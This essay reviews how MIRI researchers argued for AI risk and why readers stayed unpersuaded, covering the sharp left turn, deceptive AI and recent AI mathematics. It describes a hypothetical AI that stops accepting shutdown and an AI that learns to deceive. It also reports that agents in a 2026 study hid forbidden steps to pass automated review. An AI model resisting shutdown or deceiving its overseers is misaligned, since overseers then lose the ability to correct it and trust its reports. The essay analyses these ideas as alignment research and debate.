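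One defender of the theory proposed a test. Many bacteria can turn nutrient A into nutrient B and also B into A. Expected utility theory implies that they won't waste energy doing both at once. If a biologist finds one that does, there should be some hidden benefit, and if a thorough search finds none, that is serious evidence against the theory. This is a proper test of how evolution shapes bacteria, but a success would be little evidence about whether a trained neural network will try to seize power.

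In the discussion that followed, Ngo added that Yudkowsky may be entitled to trust his own intuitions, but other people have to decide what to believe without having them. To them, Ngo argued, a deep theory linking AI to utility looks much like somebody else's deep theory linking AI to capitalism.

### The test of mathematics

Mathematics offers a partial test, because Ngo raised it in the first session and AI has since become extremely good at it. He asked whether Yudkowsky's model ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little. He thought a "shallow" system might prove one theorem just out of human reach by learning a vast number of patterns and searching hard. He even found it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not agentic, meaning it did not pursue goals of its own. In a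 later session, Ngo predicted that shallow methods would work for mathematics, as they had for the board game Go. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, though he thought mathematics might be less shallow than Go.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, but had improved a longstanding bound on a related problem. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated findings, including a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof.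 TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) explains that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted an AI proof of the full hypothesis, written in a formal language that computers can check.

Ngo can say that AI now does mathematics that the best human mathematicians can't, without having killed anyone. This counts slightly in his favour, because in 2021 Yudkowsky was more worried about an AI at Einstein's level than about one at a village idiot's level. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had allowed for this possibility. He had also said he would be astonished if advanced mathematics proved harder for AI than inventing nanotechnology, and mathematics has come first.

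Yudkowsky can cite the kind of system that has since solved open mathematics problems. Ngo had imagined a mind that understood mathematics, and perhaps some sciences, but little else, whereas companies built general models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, describes how an early version of OpenAI's next major model solved ten open problems with computation that would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Alpöge then gave the same problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, which solved half of them within a day. Mowshowitz considers AI superhuman at coding and hacking as well. Learning these skills together seems rather like learning to drive both red and blue cars. But companies train general models because customers want them, so the models' success doesn't show that a system confined to mathematics was impossible.

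It is also hard to say whether these systems are shallow in Yudkowsky's sense. He had accepted that one could test this by giving a system a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. The systems solved open problems, whose solutions were not in the training data, which suggests some depth. But one of the ten results extended a theorem that Henry Yuen had proved in 2016. Yuen noticed that the new proof began where his paper left off and used techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew collectively. Broad memory and a lot of searching might produce such a proof. Yudkowsky's view is consistent with either answer, so the theorems don't settle his dispute with Ngo.

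Events may do more to change minds than the dispute did. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago sceptics promised to worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems. He thinks both have now happened, and complains that some people keep choosing a new sign to wait for. Someone who starts worrying because of such events has not learned Yudkowsky's theory from them.

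### Bensinger's explanations

Rob Bensinger puts more of the blame on researchers' silence. In *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* (2022), he disagreed with the suggestion that nobody had laid out the case for AI risk clearly, since he thought there were plenty of good introductions. But machine-learning researchers who became worried seldom told their colleagues. In his view, they kept quiet because AGI sounded weird, their peers might take the subject as an attack on the field, and scientists have little experience of holding back research over its distant effects. He thought money mattered less, since researchers could talk about the risk far more than they did without coming close to leaving their jobs. He wanted everyone to be much blunter.

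On this account, people need permission to talk more than they need a theory. This is easier to check because, if it is right, agreement should spread as the subject becomes respectable. It may well explain researchers who had never discussed AGI seriously, but it can't explain Ngo, who discussed it with Yudkowsky for hours and still disagreed. Social pressure can also work the other way, since people in a worried community may keep their doubts to themselves.

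Bensinger's 2023 posts are more useful to a critic. Although he had told David Chalmers that the case was not a single deduction, he numbered his reasons in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, and one of them restates the lesson of the time machine. Bensinger thinks that if somebody picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhuman feat of technology, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans powerful enough to succeed tend to involve gaining resources and removing obstacles. He separately claims that current methods are on course to produce AIs whose plans resemble that random choice more than they resemble the plans of brilliant humans.

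Separating the two claims lets a reader accept the first and question the second. Developers train AIs on human writing and human judgements, and don't pick plans at random, so a critic can ask how much of the danger remains after that training. A critic also needs no special talent to recheck some of his other reasons over time, such as that researchers can't see what is going on inside neural networks and that the field isn't taking the problem seriously. They can then say exactly which one they reject.

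## The unnoticed problems in Soares's posts of 2022 and 2023

Nate Soares described the communication gap more narrowly than Yudkowsky did. He thought alignment researchers were overlooking particular problems, and he pointed out two of them in posts in 2022 and 2023. This makes his claims easier to examine, because a reader can ask whether a problem is real without first learning a theory of intelligence.

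In these posts, Soares denied that alignment is extraordinarily hard and compared it to other sciences that people have mastered. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the parts he considered central. In a follow-up about other researchers' plans, he predicted "death by problem not assailed". If he is right, failing to convince researchers to work on those parts is one of the main ways humanity could die.

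### Why abilities might spread further than alignment

Soares calls the first problem the sharp left turn. He expects that some AI will eventually begin to work well far outside its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering without practising each one. Humans similarly reached the moon, though evolution had never selected them for rocket engineering.

He expects this because an AI that learns to plan, check its beliefs and get around obstacles in one setting can use those skills in another. Training on almost any difficult task therefore pushes an AI towards the same abilities.

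When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail, so reality "hits back", as Yudkowsky put it. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards human ones. Reality doesn't hit back at a goal that fits every training case but differs from the intended goal in other situations. Physics would be as useful to an AI that wanted to fill the universe with diamonds as to one that wanted people to flourish.

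Soares adds that the new abilities will break restraints that seemed to work. He imagines a company that trains its AI to leave a video game when certain characters tell it to, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. The AI then becomes able to plan in unfamiliar settings, where being switched off would interfere with its aims, and stops accepting shutdown.

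Soares's main analogy extends MIRI's usual one with natural selection. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception rather than starting to have sex in order to spread their genes.

The main weakness of the analogy between natural selection and AI training is that natural selection has no foresight, whereas developers can look for this kind of failure and change the training. Soares agrees that this gives developers a better chance. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, points out a related difference. Natural selection couldn't have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes, whereas AIs learn early from human writing what honesty is. The analogy shows that a process without foresight can produce great abilities without the matching goal, but Soares still needs to show that this is also likely when people supervise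 the process.

### A summary in place of an argument

In his 2022 post, Soares responds at some length to people who say that a larger organisation, such as a government, would already have a slightly weaker AI and could use it to stop any single AI from taking over. He replies that humans abruptly overtook other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight they could carry. They answer that evolution was a poor designer, or that humans pulled ahead by inventing culture, and AIs will not be the first to invent it. Soares then says that refusing to believe in a problem is a sure way not to solve it, and summarises his view "instead of arguing for it". He later grants that readers may not be convinced, and that convincing them might mean going through the counterarguments in detail.

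A reader could finish the post unpersuaded without having missed anything, because the post doesn't answer the serious objection about culture. Ngo had raised a version of that objection the year before.

Soares also expects sceptics to stay sceptical until it is too late, because people have already seen most of the warning evidence he expects. He anticipates the charge that this makes his view unfalsifiable, and responds by stating in advance what his view allows, such as language models learning to answer moral questions as well as other questions. In the follow-up, he complains that people kept treating this ability as a test of his view, "apparently impervious to my cries" that he had never predicted otherwise.

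This is a fair answer, since an observation can't refute a theory that allowed for it. But Ngo had wanted predictions that could fail, and Soares offers few. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He doesn't specify the levels, and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them. AI has since proved famous mathematical conjectures, but an outsider can't tell whether that passes one of his levels. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would certainly convince him, but he admits this evidence would come too late to be useful.

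### Readers who rebuilt the argument

Several readers tried to supply what was missing. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022), by four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided the argument into three claims: an AI's abilities will spread to many domains, alignment methods that worked before will fail during this transition, and people won't be able to step in. The researchers listed as optional the claims that all the abilities spread at the same time and that this happens suddenly, so someone who shows that AI improves gradually has refuted only an optional part. They also suggested mechanisms. For example, an AI might learn by writing notes to itself, so that much of what it learned would never pass through its developers' training. One of the four later said that writing the post had helped them understand the idea "better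 (or at all)".

A commenter on Soares's post listed four possible reasons to expect a sharp left turn and asked which steps were missing. Two were that an AI might learn the wrong goal and that it might seize control of whatever rewards it. The commenter wondered why researchers couldn't study both in current systems.

These readers took the post seriously and still couldn't find the whole argument in it. A more sympathetic reader, in *Sharp Left Turn*, was surprised that people in the field had "completely missed" the part about how alignment breaks. That part is only a few paragraphs long and relies on a metaphor about sliding into a well.

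The fullest reconstruction is *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), in which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviews both sides. He starts from a loop in which people think up ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Through this loop, humans invented science, contraception and video games without outside help, and each invention gave them choices their instincts had not prepared them for. The world corrects their mistakes about physics however far the loop takes them, but nothing similar corrects their mistakes about what is good.

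Byrnes agrees with critics that evolution is not a great analogy, and replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. Ev gives humans sensible drives 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa, and returns in 2025 to find them drinking Coca-Cola and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev can think ahead, which answers part of the objection about foresight. But she leaves humans alone for 100,000 years, and Byrnes accepts that developers could supervise AIs much more closely.

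Byrnes then presents the opposite case, from the researchers Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, that alignment will generalize further than capabilities. People usually know what they want before they know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to things nobody can yet do. Byrnes replies that the AI's good motives might not survive repeated changes in how it understands the world, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

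In the comments, a reader argued that AI would improve gradually and that developers would learn from each new model. Byrnes twice replied that the reader had missed his point, and explained it again. The reader then said the explanation was clear, but still did not think they had missed anything. They had been responding to what other people say about AI progress, and thought they and Byrnes largely agreed. An expert can evidently sense a gap in a listener's understanding that the listener doesn't recognise even after a further explanation.

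Much of what readers lacked on the sharp left turn was argument. Other writers could supply many of the missing steps in ordinary prose, and readers could say which ones they doubted. Intuition may still affect how likely each step seems, but Soares's post isn't detailed enough to show that intuition was the main obstacle.

### A story about deception

The second problem concerns attempts to train an AI not to deceive people. Soares had met researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think this might simply work. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), he wrote that the approach faced an obstacle he had not seen others notice on their own. He hid his short summary so that readers could first try to find the obstacle themselves, and warned that the summary was "a sazen of sorts", meaning that it was accurate but might not convey the idea to someone who didn't already understand it.

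"Sazen" is Sabien's word for a phrase that accurately sums up an idea for people who already understand it, but doesn't convey it to anyone else and may mislead them. One of Sabien's examples is telling someone to do a backflip by jumping high, throwing their hands up and bringing their knees to their hands. Someone who can do a backflip will recognise the description, but a beginner could follow it exactly and land on their head.

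This explains why a short summary might fail, but it is no reason to stop explaining. Sabien doubts that experiences are beyond words, and thinks conveying them "takes work". His partner, Logan Strohl, wrote about 14,000 words to explain one eight-word sentence. Calling a phrase a sazen also doesn't show that the idea behind it is true, because people who believe a mistaken theory can recognise a neat summary of it too.

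Soares's longer explanation is an invented story about an AI, and he calls the story unlikely and implausible. He uses it to argue that an AI can come to deceive people by combining general skills that aren't deceptive on their own, such as looking at a problem from another angle. In his view, developers can't train those skills away without crippling the AI, and deception will remain useful to it unless they can change that.

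In notes on a draft by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, Soares gave a simpler example. Someone might want an AI to keep believing that the Earth is flat. If the AI learns trigonometry and compares the shadows in two distant cities, it can work out that the Earth is round. Soares thinks it is similarly hard to stop a capable AI from finding out that a lie would help it. This example may teach the idea better than the story does, because readers can follow the reasoning without imagining an AI's thoughts. But an AI could know that a lie would help and still not lie. Soares claims that preventing an AI from using such knowledge is hard for similar reasons, and admits that he barely defends this claim.

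Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raised objections to a draft of *Deep Deceptiveness*. He thought most people who wanted honest AIs planned to train them to report their thinking faithfully, and would find a story about that plan more compelling. He also thought the AI in the draft's story had failed to understand the consequences of its actions, a kind of problem ARC already had in mind. If so, the problem was more widely noticed than Soares believed. Soares disagreed with Xu's description of the failure, but accepted that some readers would prefer a story about the other plan and encouraged someone else to write one. When Xu asked why the AI would do something so elaborate instead of something mundane, Soares called it a fine question and admitted there was "further distillation to do".

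A later reviewer counted the post among the most important influences on their view of alignment. They had forgotten reading it, and realised only while reviewing it that one of their own articles retold part of the story. But they wanted someone to develop the idea "with less reliance on stories". This reader had taken something from the story, but an expert like Xu still needed to know which of its details mattered.

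### The exchange with Karnofsky

Soares had more success in conversation. In late 2022, he objected that Karnofsky's writing on AI risk had left out a key difficulty, and the two had a long written discussion about it. Karnofsky then summarised Soares's view in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and they revised the summary until both were reasonably happy with it.

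They imagined training a very large language model to imitate an alignment researcher called Alice. Soares argued that to go beyond anything Alice has already done, the model must learn general habits, such as asking what it is really trying to achieve and removing obstacles. Human writing is full of examples of these habits but contains far less that would teach a model to avoid dangerous actions in strange new situations. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world wouldn't either, because it would be a bad plan. Her ordinary good behaviour therefore can't show the model which kind of person she is.

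Karnofsky thought that a realistic amount of training might teach a model to avoid obviously terrible actions. He also thought an AI could do good research while being unreflective and rather stupid in other ways.

When Karnofsky asked Soares why he was about 85% confident, Soares described a game. One player proposes a way the AI might go wrong, the other names something in the training data that would have prevented it, and they continue until one of them has to say something far-fetched. Soares had played both sides in his head. He conceded that players would struggle to agree on whose claims were more far-fetched, and wrote, "i suspect that this is a frustrating answer".

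The game is more useful than Yudkowsky's unfinished homework, because other people can at least try it. But someone who plays alone has no referee and may just be rehearsing what they already believe. Karnofsky said he didn't trust Soares to have thought about the matter as well as Soares believed he had. He also thought several machine-learning researchers understood the intuition and rejected it, though he wasn't sure.

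A patient exchange can improve understanding without producing agreement. Karnofsky said he had not understood this line of thinking before, and he came to see it as a plausible way for alignment to be very hard, but he still thought it much less likely than Soares did. In the comments on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, another reader restated part of the argument and also gave it much less weight than Soares did, despite thinking the imagined training plan "pretty doomed".

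Karnofsky also proposed that Soares should shift his view if AIs trained by roughly current methods did really useful alignment research while still seeming silly in important ways, and everyone was still alive. Soares doubted that this would be a clear signal, because people often had high hopes for research that he considered hopeless.

### Training out deception in 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provided a partial test in August 2026. It used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small models, including deception. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and checked the score. For deception, the target was a small version of Google's Gemma that sometimes made false statements under pressure despite having the correct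 information.

The best method made the model more honest. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen, to conversations of up to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to a model 4.5 times as large. The method also beat the ideas of experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method but could not revise it after seeing results.

Soares had warned about this kind of success in *Deep Deceptiveness*. He wrote that making a young AI honest might well seem easy, but that this would be little evidence about a more capable one. He compared the problem to people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians but might drop a bomb that killed tens of thousands. The study shows that honesty training can carry over to new questions and somewhat larger models. It doesn't test what happens when an AI acquires new ways of thinking, so it is only weak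 evidence against his view.

The agents' own behaviour may be more relevant to Soares's worry. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. In some of the excluded runs, an agent hid a forbidden step so that its method would pass an automated review. In these cases a capable AI deceived its overseers in pursuit of an ordinary goal, though the study doesn't show that the deception arose in the way Soares describes.

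The study only partly meets Karnofsky's test. The agents did useful alignment research without any catastrophe, but the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that existing tests could measure. Karnofsky had asked for signs that an AI could grapple with the harder problem and go beyond existing research.

### The 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares had a whole book to explain themselves to people outside the field, and they again relied heavily on stories. Barnett and colleagues complained that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the pair's earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with premises not fully explained. Another reader, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, had hoped to learn in detail how modern AI works and why current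 safety methods would fail, but found a "completely abstract argument".

The parables worked better for some people. The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* wanted a simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's case and mostly found it. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reader who liked the parables still objected that the book slides between claiming that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's and claiming that everyone dies however anyone builds it. The reader was very sympathetic to the first claim but thought the steps from it to the second were dubious.

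One critic, who already believed the danger was real and had given copies of the book to two mathematics professors, thought allegory was taking the place of technical explanation. The critic objected to an essay that made a case similar to the book's by comparing an AI to one of many complicated shapes that all pass the same test. The critic said that neural networks tend to find simple solutions, so counting the possible shapes doesn't show which one training will produce, and that the essay needed to explain why the simplest solution would be dangerous.

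A member of MIRI's staff replied that the simplest solution might still not be the one developers intended. This is reasonable, but it is a different argument from the one about many shapes. He also said that he now mostly wanted to alarm policymakers and the public, because further debate with insiders brought diminishing returns. He added that he would need a while to digest the critic's technical point, so in this exchange the critic was trying to convey an idea that the other side had not absorbed.

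Carlsmith criticizes the argument itself. He accepts that AIs may have strange, inhuman motives, and that this would be disastrous in an AI trusted to reshape the world as it saw fit. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, and that such AIs could be strange in many ways and still be safe. People can use image classifiers reliably, for example, even though the classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to refuse power.

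He also thinks that people worried about alignment often try to have the evidence "both ways", counting an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard but not counting good behaviour as a sign that it is easy. He accepts that someone could consistently treat neither as evidence and use the bad cases only as illustrations. Soares came close to that position in 2022, when he said that correct moral answers were not much evidence either way.

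Carlsmith thanks Soares for discussing these issues with him at length, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to a lack of explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to have published a reply. Carlsmith expects them to say that the good behaviour AIs have shown in new situations differs importantly from the kind that matters most. To defend that answer, they would probably need the detailed case for a sharp left turn that Soares left out of his 2022 post.
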